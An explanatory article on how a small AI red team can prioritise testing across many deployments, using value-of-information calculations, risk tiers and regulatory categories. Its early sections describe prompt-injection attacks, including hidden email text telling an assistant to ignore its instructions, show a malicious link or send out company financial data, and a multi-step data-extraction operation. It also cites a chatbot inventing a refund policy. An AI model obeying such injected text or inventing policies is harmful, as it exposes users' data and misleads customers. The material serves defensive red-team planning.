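# How a small red team should divide its time across many AI deployments

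## What a red team does, and why it cannot test everything

An AI red team is a group of people who attack an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it can cause harm. They might try to trick an assistant into leaking private files, or use a product the way a confused customer would and see what goes wrong. Other people are often responsible for fixing the problems they find.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to attack its own side's classified computer systems. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, and the practice spread widely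 after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Since then the number of things to attack has grown very fast. A deployment is one AI product or feature in use, including its model, instructions, tools, data, filters and users. Several deployments often share one base model, the underlying AI model that does the reading and writing. A red team's portfolio is all the deployments it is responsible for. A handful of people can have a portfolio of hundreds of deployments, so somebody has to decide what not to test.

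### Attacking the whole product

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden text, which tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. Language models are bad at distinguishing their operator's instructions from text they are only supposed to process, so when the user asks for a summary, the assistant may follow the hidden text and show the link in a place the user trusts. Clicking on it could install malware or give away data. An attack that hides instructions in material the AI system reads is a prompt injection.

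The scammer in this story never logs in to anything, and the damage depends heavily on what the assistant has permission to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a more harmful version in its guide to red-teaming tools. In that version, the assistant can also send emails and search private company data, so a hidden instruction can make it send the company's financial data to the attacker. Both versions use the same trick, so a red team that looked only at the model would miss the difference between them.

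Before starting, the team needs a threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses that matter and the situations in which they could cause harm. CSET compares this to hiring people to break into a bank vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone talking an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only make the employee suspicious. A vault that withstands one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it.

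Microsoft's team plays the part of attackers and also of ordinary users, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) describes how Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court although nobody had hacked anything.

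A team cannot test each base model once and apply the result to every deployment built on it, although some of what it learns does carry over. If a small model cannot read encoded instructions, for instance, they are not worth trying against any product that uses it. But the same model can help one customer write stories and help a hospital summarise patient records, and a failure in the hospital matters far more. Products also have weak points outside the model. In one video-processing application, Microsoft's team found that outdated video software let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online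 that he advises organisations to "red team the entire car", of which the model is only the engine.

Testing an entire system takes time and some ingenuity. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the team first used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a system's internal functions. It then planted hidden instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions. Finally, the team ran the script and extracted private user data. The team wrote the prompts by hand, and each step depended on the results of the previous one.

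Not everyone agrees on how broadly to define red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly test things they have already built, when a red team should question a project from its first day, including whether it needs AI at all. Their criticism is reasonable, but a company with hundreds of AI products already in use must decide where to send its experts next month. For that decision, the narrower meaning, an expert attack on a particular deployment, is more useful because a manager can estimate how many days the attack will take and plan for it.

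### How it differs from benchmarks and penetration tests

People often confuse red teaming with two other kinds of testing, both of them useful and both of them easier to schedule.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the responses. Anyone can run it on ten models and compare the results, which is hard to do with red teaming. But a benchmark covers only the harms its designers had in mind. When Microsoft's team wanted to know whether a new model could talk people into scams, it got the model to accept the scamming task and connected it to speech software, so that the system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A list of prompts written in advance would not have produced this test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the freedom to adapt to the system under test as a key advantage of red teams over benchmarks.

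Software can now send thousands of attacks without an expert operating it, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that such automated methods leave it unclear what counts as red teaming. A reasonable rule of thumb is that testing counts if the tester changes the next attack because of what the last one revealed. Running a stored list of prompts does not count, even if every prompt is hostile.

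A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, usually through technical faults such as outdated software or badly set permissions. AI red teaming borrows a lot from penetration testing, and the outdated video software above is the sort of fault a penetration tester looks for. A penetration tester can normally reproduce a fault after finding it, but Sherrets told CSO Online that the same attack on an AI system may work only one time in 100. If the attempts are independent, ten would have roughly a 10% chance of revealing the weakness, and it would take about 300 to raise that chance to 95%. The red team also has to estimate how often a failure happens and judge whether the output is harmful, which can be more a matter of opinion than whether a password was stolen.

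Sinha and colleagues point out that a small code change often fixes a conventional software fault, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The product's owner has to build protection around the weakness instead, and the red team may have to return to test whether it works.

AI red teams and conventional red teams have worked separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. All of the AI papers involved an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. They argue that the two professions should merge because real attackers target whatever is weakest. Others reply that AI is different enough to need its own methods, and that making it follow those of computer security would hold the field back. The argument for merging complicates planning for a small team, because a proper test of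 one deployment may need both sets of skills and few people have both.

### The shortage in figures

Microsoft's figures show how wide the gap can be. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review before release between July 2025 and June 2026. A short questionnaire determined which requirements applied to each case. In the same period, the company handled more than 450 cases under its Sensitive Uses programme, which covers uses of AI that could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

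Microsoft's AI Red Team, which concentrates on new and high-impact technology, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. The true figure is probably not much higher, because Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* put the 2024 total at 67, and the company describes the 2025 total as 1.5 times that.

Dividing 2,500 reviews by 100 operations gives one operation for every 25 reviews. This is only a rough guide. The reviews run from mid-2025 to mid-2026 and the operations cover calendar 2025, so the two periods share just six months. One operation may also cover several products. By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products, or about 1.25 products per operation. At that rate, 100 operations would cover 125 products, or one product tested for every 20 reviews.

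The units do not match well either. A review can concern a single feature, so one product may have several reviews. Some operations test a base model that many products later use. Microsoft's product teams also do their own red teaming, with tools and guidance from the experts, so a product that the central team never touched may still have been tested.

Most of these corrections make the gap look smaller, but they seem unlikely to close it. Closing it would require each operation to cover 25 reviewed cases at once. Even if the team had considered only the Sensitive Uses cases, there would have been more than four for every operation it ran.

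Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video as well as AI agents. That is about three and a half times Microsoft's total, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the teams are of different kinds, and an exercise and an operation may take very different amounts of work. Both totals are still only in the hundreds for a year of work at two of the richest companies in the world.

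Expanding the team may not be enough, because demand is growing and the right people are hard to find. Microsoft's output grew by half in a year, but nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases it has processed since 2019 arrived in the latest twelve months. Its team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, who cannot stand in for one another. In its July 2026 post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft concedes that no single internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to test for the riskiest failures. It has funded 18 university labs and is recruiting a network of outside specialists to help with testing. Software helps too, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the volume of products had already made fully manual testing impractical. Outside help and software let the experts cover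 more, but someone still has to decide how to divide their time.

### Three decisions and a worked example

The team has to decide which deployments to test, how deeply to test each one, and when to test it again. All three decisions draw on the same working days. If the team spends a month testing one product in depth, nobody tests the others during that month, and retesting a product that has changed since its last test may delay a new product's first test until next year.

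A hypothetical company with 200 deployments illustrates the trade-offs. Ten are agents, meaning AI systems that can act by themselves, and these ten can spend money or change records. Another 50 are assistants that talk to customers. The remaining 140 are internal tools, such as one that tidies up meeting notes.

The company's red team has 800 person-days a year for planned work. Five experts would provide that if each had 160 days left after holidays, training and urgent requests. The team divides this work into engagements, each covering one deployment. A deep engagement takes 40 person-days, a standard one takes 10 and a light one takes 2. Two people could complete a deep engagement in four weeks. In a light one, a single person has two days to try the most likely attacks.

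The table shows how many person-days it would take to give every deployment in a group the same treatment once.

| Group | Deep (40 days each) | Standard (10 days each) | Light (2 days each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 customer-facing assistants | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 140 internal tools | 5,600 | 1,400 | 280 |
| All 200 deployments | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 |

Deep engagements for every deployment would take 8,000 person-days, or ten years of the team's time, and by then many of the products would be gone or unrecognisable. Standard engagements for all of them would take two and a half years. Light engagements would take half a year, but two days each leaves little time for attacks in which each step builds on the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws.

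Concentrating on the agents also limits coverage. Deep engagements on all ten would take 400 days, half the annual budget, for a twentieth of the portfolio. If the company then moved every agent to a new base model in the summer, repeating the work would take the other 400 days and leave none for customer-facing assistants.

The example assumes that every expert's day is equally useful for every job, and that a deep test of a simple tool takes as long as a deep test of a complicated agent. Neither is true for real teams. But more realistic figures would not remove the basic difficulty, or the problem with the simplest response to it, which is to give every deployment an equal share. In this company, the tool that tidies up meeting notes and the agent that can spend the company's money would each get four days a year.

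## What one test is worth

Four days spent attacking the agent will usually prevent more harm than four days spent attacking the tool that tidies meeting notes. To work out how much more, the red team first has to decide what it wants from a test.

### Four reasons to test

The most obvious reason to test a deployment is to find flaws so that someone can fix them. A company may also want to estimate how much risk remains in its portfolio, for instance before deciding whether to launch more agents. The prospect of a test may make product teams more careful. The red team can also learn new kinds of attack from a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a new model has unfamiliar abilities, Microsoft's red team explores them to define new categories of harm and build ways to measure those harms.

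These reasons lead to different schedules. A team looking for flaws goes where they are likely and would do serious damage. A team estimating risk has to include dull products as well, preferably chosen at random. If the aim is to make people careful, every product team must believe that its product could be tested. A team that wants to learn new attacks needs to test unfamiliar technology, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

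Suppose the company with 200 deployments is choosing whether to test an assistant that handles refunds or an internal tool that drafts job adverts. The refund assistant has just moved to a new model, and its owners suspect problems. The advert tool was drawn at random from the 140 internal tools, none of which anyone has tested. A team looking for flaws would test the refund assistant, but a team estimating the risk in the internal tools would test the advert tool, because even a disastrous result for the refund assistant would reveal almost nothing about the internal tools.

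Tax authorities face the same conflict, which Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) measured in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They took US tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the tax agency had selected at random and examined almost line by line, so they knew what an audit of each would find. They then simulated an agency that could audit only 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year. The table shows the tax each method recovered, how far its estimate of the average underpayment was off across 20 runs, and how much individual runs varied.

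| How the agency picks returns | Tax recovered | Average error | Scatter between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| By lot, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The mixed method recovered nearly as much money as the purely targeted one, and its estimates were accurate on average over many runs. But a real agency gets only one run, and a single estimate from the mixed method could easily be wrong by a third. A red team's estimate would be even less reliable, since it completes far fewer than 600 tests a year.

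Software testers draw a similar distinction. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, separate testing that hunts for bugs from testing that imitates normal use to see how reliable a program is. They show mathematically that the method which finds the most failures can leave users with the less reliable program, because it may turn up trivial problems that almost never occur in practice. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of a red team's work. (A finding is a flaw that a test has shown and that the team can reproduce.)

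AI red teams do not always say which of these purposes they are pursuing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theoretical foundation, and infers from existing practice that its main aim is a comprehensive view of the harm a system could do. That would serve all four purposes, but a small team doesn't have time for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that people disagree about what red teaming can show and when it works. Some of that disagreement probably comes from treating a search for flaws as an estimate of risk.

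### Putting a price on a test

Finding flaws is the easiest of the four purposes to price. A serious flaw is a weakness that would lead the company to change, restrict or withdraw a deployment if it knew. The value of a test is then p × d × f × L, where:

- p is the chance that the deployment has a serious flaw the company doesn't know about;
- d is the detection probability, the chance that the test finds such a flaw if there is one;
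- f is the chance that the finding leads to a working fix that would not have happened anyway;
- L is the average loss that the fix prevents.

L has to account for the chance that nobody ever exploits the flaw. If a weakness in a payment agent has a 25% chance of leading to a $20 million fraud, L is $5 million. The red team gets no credit in f for a flaw that the product's own engineers would have fixed next week.

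Dividing the value by the length of the engagement gives a figure for ranking deployments. The inputs here are invented.

| Deployment | p | d | f | L | Value of the test | Days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $5,000,000 | $720,000 | 40 | $18,000 |
| Customer assistant | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Internal summariser | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $2,160 | 2 | $1,080 |

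Imagine 100 payment agents like this one. Thirty have a serious flaw, the tests find 18 of those, and about 14 get a fix they would otherwise have missed. At $5 million each, those fixes are worth roughly $72 million, or $720,000 per test. The payment agent is the least likely of the three to have a flaw and takes 20 times as long to test as the summariser, yet a day spent testing it is worth almost 17 times as much. This daily value is an average over the whole engagement, and the last days usually add less than the first.

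The formula is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, a kind of calculation that Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised in the 1960s. Information is worth whatever a person gains by being able to choose differently once they have it. Without a test, the company leaves the payment agent as it is and faces an average loss of 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million. With the test, the average loss falls to $780,000, a difference of $720,000, as shown in the table. A perfect test, with d equal to 1, would be worth only $1.2 million, because one finding in five still wouldn't produce a fix. A test is worth nothing for this purpose if no possible finding would change what the company does.

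The formula counts only findings, but value-of-information theory shows that a clean result, meaning a test that ends without a finding, can also be valuable. Suppose launching the payment agent would earn the company $1 million. The average loss would be $1.5 million, so without a test the company would keep the agent switched off. The test has an 82% chance of coming back clean, and a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 15%. The average loss is then about $730,000, so launching makes sense. Averaged over all outcomes, the clean results alone are worth $220,000. A company that holds products back until they are tested should add this to the value of a test.

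Economists have used similar reasoning to decide how much to spend on computer security. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has some information to protect, such as a customer list. Without extra protection, an attack would succeed with probability v. If the firm spends z dollars, that probability falls to S(z, v), and each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. The net benefit is:

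(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. By the same logic, if an expert's day costs the company $1,500 and a day of testing the summariser prevents $1,080 of expected loss, the summariser isn't worth testing, even when the expert has nothing else to do.

A firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of curves for how spending reduces vulnerability. With one, the best amount to spend keeps rising as vulnerability rises. With the other, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect, and in an example with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. The best amount depends on how far spending reduces the expected loss, and that reduction can be small even when the expected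 loss is large.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary manufacturer, which asks how much the next $1 million of protection would save for each of its databases. A $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection. One of equal value with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because the first few million are assumed to remove nearly all of the danger. A red team can ask the same question about its next ten days of testing.

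The model's most famous result, a ceiling on spending, is less useful. For both families of curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb left open whether this holds in general, and Willemson (2006) showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. He constructed cases that satisfy all their assumptions and justify spending up to 50%, and he got arbitrarily close to 100% after relaxing one technical condition. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest, and concludes that using the original model generally leads to too little protection. The ceiling hardly matters for a small red team, which runs out of days long before reaching it. It would allow about $550,000 for the payment agent, while 40 days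 at $1,500 a day cost $60,000.

### Hard cases

Suppose the product team already knows that a simple prompt injection makes the customer assistant reveal customers' addresses. The assistant may be the company's most dangerous product, but finding a second way to get the same addresses prevents almost no loss, because attackers can still use the first. Gordon and Loeb give the comparable example of a firm trying to sell one of its businesses, where the news can leak through so many people that watching them all would achieve very little. The company should repair the assistant or switch it off, and test it afterwards. Testing earlier makes sense if the experts suspect a different kind of harm, such as changes to customers' records, or if the owner won't act without a demonstration.

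Even when no finding could move the launch date, f should stay above zero, because a finding might still lead to a lower spending limit for the payment agent or a repair a month after launch. If f falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the payment agent's test is worth $2,250 a day and ranks below the customer assistant's. Ranking tests this way creates a bad incentive, because a manager who ignores findings will get fewer tests and may be glad of it. The company would do better to raise f, perhaps by meeting with the product's owner to agree on which findings would delay the launch. Here, the difference between a cooperative owner and a stubborn one is worth $630,000, far more than such a meeting would cost. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the red team and the product's owner agree on the desired outcomes before an engagement begins.

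The red team can't raise f by itself, because the product's owners make the repairs. The value of f also depends on the type of flaw. The owners of Microsoft's video-processing application could update the outdated software and cut that component off from the network. When a weakness in the model itself has no known repair, restricting what the product can do counts as a fix if it prevents the loss.

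The formula undervalues a test when one discovery helps many products. Suppose the internal summariser shares its document reader with 30 other tools, each with the same figures. If a flaw in the summariser has a 50% chance of affecting each of the others, and their owners can apply the same fix, the value of the test rises from $2,160 to $34,560. That is $17,280 a day, almost as much as for testing the payment agent. Only the first such test is worth this much, because testing a second tool with the same reader would mostly reveal the same flaws. Gordon and Loeb say they did not model spending that protects several things with related weaknesses.

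Someone also has to pass the discovery on. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data from AI models. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. If the summariser's owners fix their own copy of the document reader and tell nobody, the test is worth only $2,160.

Some harms are too large or too disputed to value in dollars. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A company that the larger loss would destroy can't treat the two as equal. For dangers of this size, a rule that requires testing is safer than a ranking by average loss.

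For smaller but disputed harms, the team can work backwards to find how large L must be for a test to match the value of another. Suppose an assistant sometimes hears from customers in distress, p is 0.2, d and f are both 0.5, and the test takes ten days. To match the customer assistant's $5,000 a day, L would have to be $1 million. People who can't agree on a dollar value for a customer's death may readily agree that preventing it is worth more than $1 million.

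The company also has to decide whose losses count. A bad answer to a customer in distress might do them serious harm without hurting the company. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that includes losses to other people and organisations. Without that extension, a company using the model will send its experts to protect its own money first.

### When the inputs are guesses

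One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities in their model, and new AI products rarely have years of incident data. The errors also multiply, so if all four inputs are double their true values, the result is 16 times its true value. Even a good estimate can go out of date quickly, because attacks tend to come in bursts. In simulations, a firm did better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrived than by sticking to a fixed plan (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*).

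The objection is a good reason not to quote $720,000 to the finance department. It is a weaker reason not to use the formula to rank deployments, because the order stays the same even if the company overestimates every loss by a factor of three. Errors that affect only one deployment can change the order, and the team can look for them by changing the inputs and recalculating.

| Change to the inputs | Payment agent | Customer assistant | Internal summariser |
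|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18,000 | $5,000 | $1,080 |
| Agent's p falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,080 |
| Agent's p and d both halve | $4,500 | $5,000 | $1,080 |
| Agent's L falls from $5 million to $1 million | $3,600 | $5,000 | $1,080 |
| Assistant's f rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | $18,000 | $9,000 | $1,080 |
| Summariser's p, d and f all rise to 1 | $18,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The payment agent's lead over the summariser is very secure. A day on the summariser would be worth only $10,000 even if it were certain that the summariser had a flaw, the test found it and the owner fixed it. The payment agent's lead over the customer assistant is less secure. A large error in p alone would not reverse the order, but two moderate errors in the same direction would.

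When the order depends on one input, the team can spend an hour checking that input before committing 40 days. It could ask the finance department how much the payment agent can transfer without a person's approval. If the answer doesn't settle the order, the two deployments are probably close enough that choosing the wrong one first will make little difference.

A team that writes down no numbers will still test some products before others, but its guesses will be harder to challenge. The inputs don't all need the same effort. Across the three deployments, p, d and f each differ by at most a factor of two, while the loss from the payment agent is 250 times the loss from the summariser. A team with time to estimate only one input carefully should estimate the possible loss.

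## Risk tiers: sorting deployments by possible harm

The company with 200 deployments would need about five working weeks to estimate the possible loss from each one, even at an hour per deployment. Someone would have to redo the estimates whenever a product changed, and product managers would dispute many of them. Sorting deployments into a few risk tiers is quicker. Deployments in the same tier get the same testing requirements because the company judges their possible harm to be similar.

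Tiers are less precise than dollar estimates, but people find them easier to agree on. Two managers who would give very different estimates of the losses from a faulty refund assistant will probably agree on whether it can issue refunds. Tiers can also make testing a duty. If every product in the top tier must be tested before launch, a manager in a hurry has to ask for an exception, and somebody has to sign it.

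### Sorting 200 deployments

The company starts with an inventory, because the red team can't sort deployments it doesn't know about. For each deployment, the inventory lists the owner, the base model, the users, the data it can read and the actions it can take. It should include products bought from other companies and old ones that are still running.

Each owner then answers a few factual questions. "How risky is your product?" would be a bad one, since most owners would say "not very". The company asks these instead:

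1. Can it send messages, spend money or change records without a person approving each action?
2. Can it read confidential or personal data?
3. Can outsiders give it text, either by chatting with it or through emails, files or web pages that it reads?
4. Do its answers affect anyone's health, safety, job, credit or legal rights?

Software applies a fixed rule to the answers. A deployment goes in the high tier if the answer to question 4 is yes, or if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are all yes. Otherwise, it goes in the medium tier if the answer to question 1 or question 3 is yes, and in the low tier if both answers are no.

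The combination of the first three answers matters because some attacks need all three conditions. In an example from CSET's guide, a hidden instruction makes an email assistant send a company's financial data to a stranger. The attacker needs a way to get text to the assistant, data worth stealing and a way to get it out. Removing any one of these would stop that attack.

An expert reviews the cases the rule handles badly, such as when a product has an ability that none of the questions mentions or its owner answers "don't know". The expert can move a deployment to a higher or lower tier but has to write down why.

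Finally, each tier gets a testing duty. The company's sorting might come out like this:

| Tier | Deployments | Testing duty | Expert days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | A deep engagement every year | 480 |
| Medium | 60 | A standard engagement every three years | 200 |
| Low | 128 | Tests by the product's own team, plus 20 light spot checks a year across the tier | 40 |
| Total | 200 | | 720 |

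That leaves 80 of the team's 800 days for reviewing difficult cases and dealing with surprises.

The tiers differ from the company's original groups. Only seven of its ten agents are in the high tier. One of the other three books meeting rooms, and it can't read anything confidential or receive text from outsiders. Two internal tools are also in the high tier, including one that ranks job applicants. That tool can't take actions, but a bad ranking could keep someone from getting a job.

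### How Microsoft sorts its products

Microsoft's review process similarly uses a short questionnaire and automatic routing. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft rewrote the routing rules, partly so that people with no expertise in AI risk could get a first idea of how risky their product was. It also added checks that each release assessment suits the product. The simpler questionnaire needs these checks because non-experts will sometimes misunderstand a question. Microsoft does not say how often the checks overturn an assessment.

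Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes core requirements that always apply and extra ones for particular situations, rather than a single series of tiers. For example, an agent has different extra requirements from a chatbot that holds long personal conversations. This lets the company add a rule about a new ability without sorting every product again.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme is the closest thing to a top tier. A product needs a review if its foreseeable use or misuse could meet any of three criteria, which concern legal status and life opportunities, injury, and human rights. Microsoft's examples are a system that decides who gets health care first, one that warns factory workers of danger, and image-recognition cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble.

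The words "foreseeable use or misuse" make these criteria broad. People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, so Microsoft can easily foresee that people will ask a general chatbot about their health. A company that considered only the chatbot's intended purpose might never classify it as a health product.

Two products that went through this review needed very different tests. The Sensitive Uses label brought both extra attention but didn't identify which failures to look for. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified because it can act for its user. Microsoft's AI Red Team helped identify the main risks, including prompt injection, and the product's developers then built tests for them. Copilot Health qualified because it handles medical questions. One worry was that it would answer without asking for important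 details, such as whether a user with a sore calf had just taken a long flight. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, alongside some targeted red teaming.

At Microsoft, the risk level also determines who does the testing. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the central AI Red Team manually tests products the company designates as high risk. Developers of other products generally do their own red teaming, and the company reviews the results before launch. The central team is independent of the developers, so the people testing a high-risk product have no launch date to meet.

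The red team's 2026 remit is "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". A familiar kind of product can be far more dangerous than a new one, but there is good reason to consider novelty as well as harm. Product teams can follow existing guidance when they test a familiar chatbot, but nobody has written guidance for an ability that appeared last month. A questionnaire alone can only cover dangers that its writers already knew about. Microsoft also has an Emerging Technologies programme that looks for risks its formal policies don't yet cover, for example in agents that operate a computer as a person would.

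### Legal and banking categories

Governments and bank regulators sort AI systems by possible harm too, and a company may have to use their categories alongside its own.

The European Union's AI Act classifies two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The second is AI with a purpose on the Act's list, which National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Some systems in those fields can be exempt, for instance if they only perform a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples, but they will not be binding even when final.

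The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, using measures and thresholds that suit each system's purpose. It also requires protection against attacks. But it sets no minimum number of testing days or attempted attacks, so two companies could meet the same duty with very different amounts of testing. It is more specific about the most capable general-purpose models, whose makers must carry out and document adversarial testing.

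The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a week before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that defines a "high-impact" category for AI used by US federal agencies. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum requires agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards, and it gave them a year to comply. If an agency can't inspect the underlying model, it has to test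 by sending queries and observing the output, but it can decide how many queries to send.

US bank regulators come closest to linking a system's class with the depth of its testing. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7, which banks had followed for 15 years to manage the risks of relying on statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. The new text sorts models by materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the model) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that the rigour of testing should match a model's materiality and complexity. For an immaterial model, a bank may need only to record that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

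This guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, the main subjects of AI red teaming, and banks face no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. A red team can still borrow its idea of combining exposure with purpose.

| Category | What places a system in it | What it means for testing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk | Use in a regulated product, or a purpose on a list | Testing is compulsory, but the provider chooses the depth | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
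| US federal high-impact | A principal role in decisions that significantly affect rights or safety | Testing is compulsory, but the agency chooses the depth | The deadline for agencies passed in April 2026 |
| Material model in US banking | Exposure and purpose | More material models need more rigorous testing | Voluntary guidance, without generative or agentic AI |

All three categories involve more than paperwork, but none sets the number of days a red team should spend. They also omit some expensive dangers. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both the EU and the federal categories because it makes no decisions about a person's rights or safety, yet a flaw in the payment agent in the earlier example cost an average of $5 million. The company can safely put every product the law classes as high-risk in its own high tier, but it shouldn't assume that the other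 products belong in lower tiers.

### Meta's automated reviews

Automatic sorting saves the most time when hardly anyone checks the result, and Meta has gone far in that direction. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. These assessments cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information, among other things. They are broader than red teaming but raise the same question of which products an expert should see.

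Under the old system, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it reached Meta's billions of users. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human assessors still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

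Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more products to launch faster with less scrutiny. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, saying a company that wants both speed and quality will have to use more AI, with people checking it.

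Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that experts would still handle new and complicated issues. However, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. The protection these limits offer therefore depends on which decisions count as low-risk, and the people who most want to launch have a large say in that.

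In October 2025 the company went further and cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said that technology could now handle routine processes, as Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. A month later, senators complained in a letter about scam adverts that the cuts had reached staff who worked on reviews required by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, argues that the commission's 2020 order obliges Meta to assess every new or modified product that uses consumer data. On that reading, Meta must still assess each of these products, though it may automate the work.

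Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes Meta's system as of March 2026. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI makes the first pass and experts check it for accuracy, with fully manual review as the fallback. That sounds more cautious than the instant decisions in the 2025 documents. Protti says the programme finds risks earlier and produces better results, but he gives no figures for the risks it misses.

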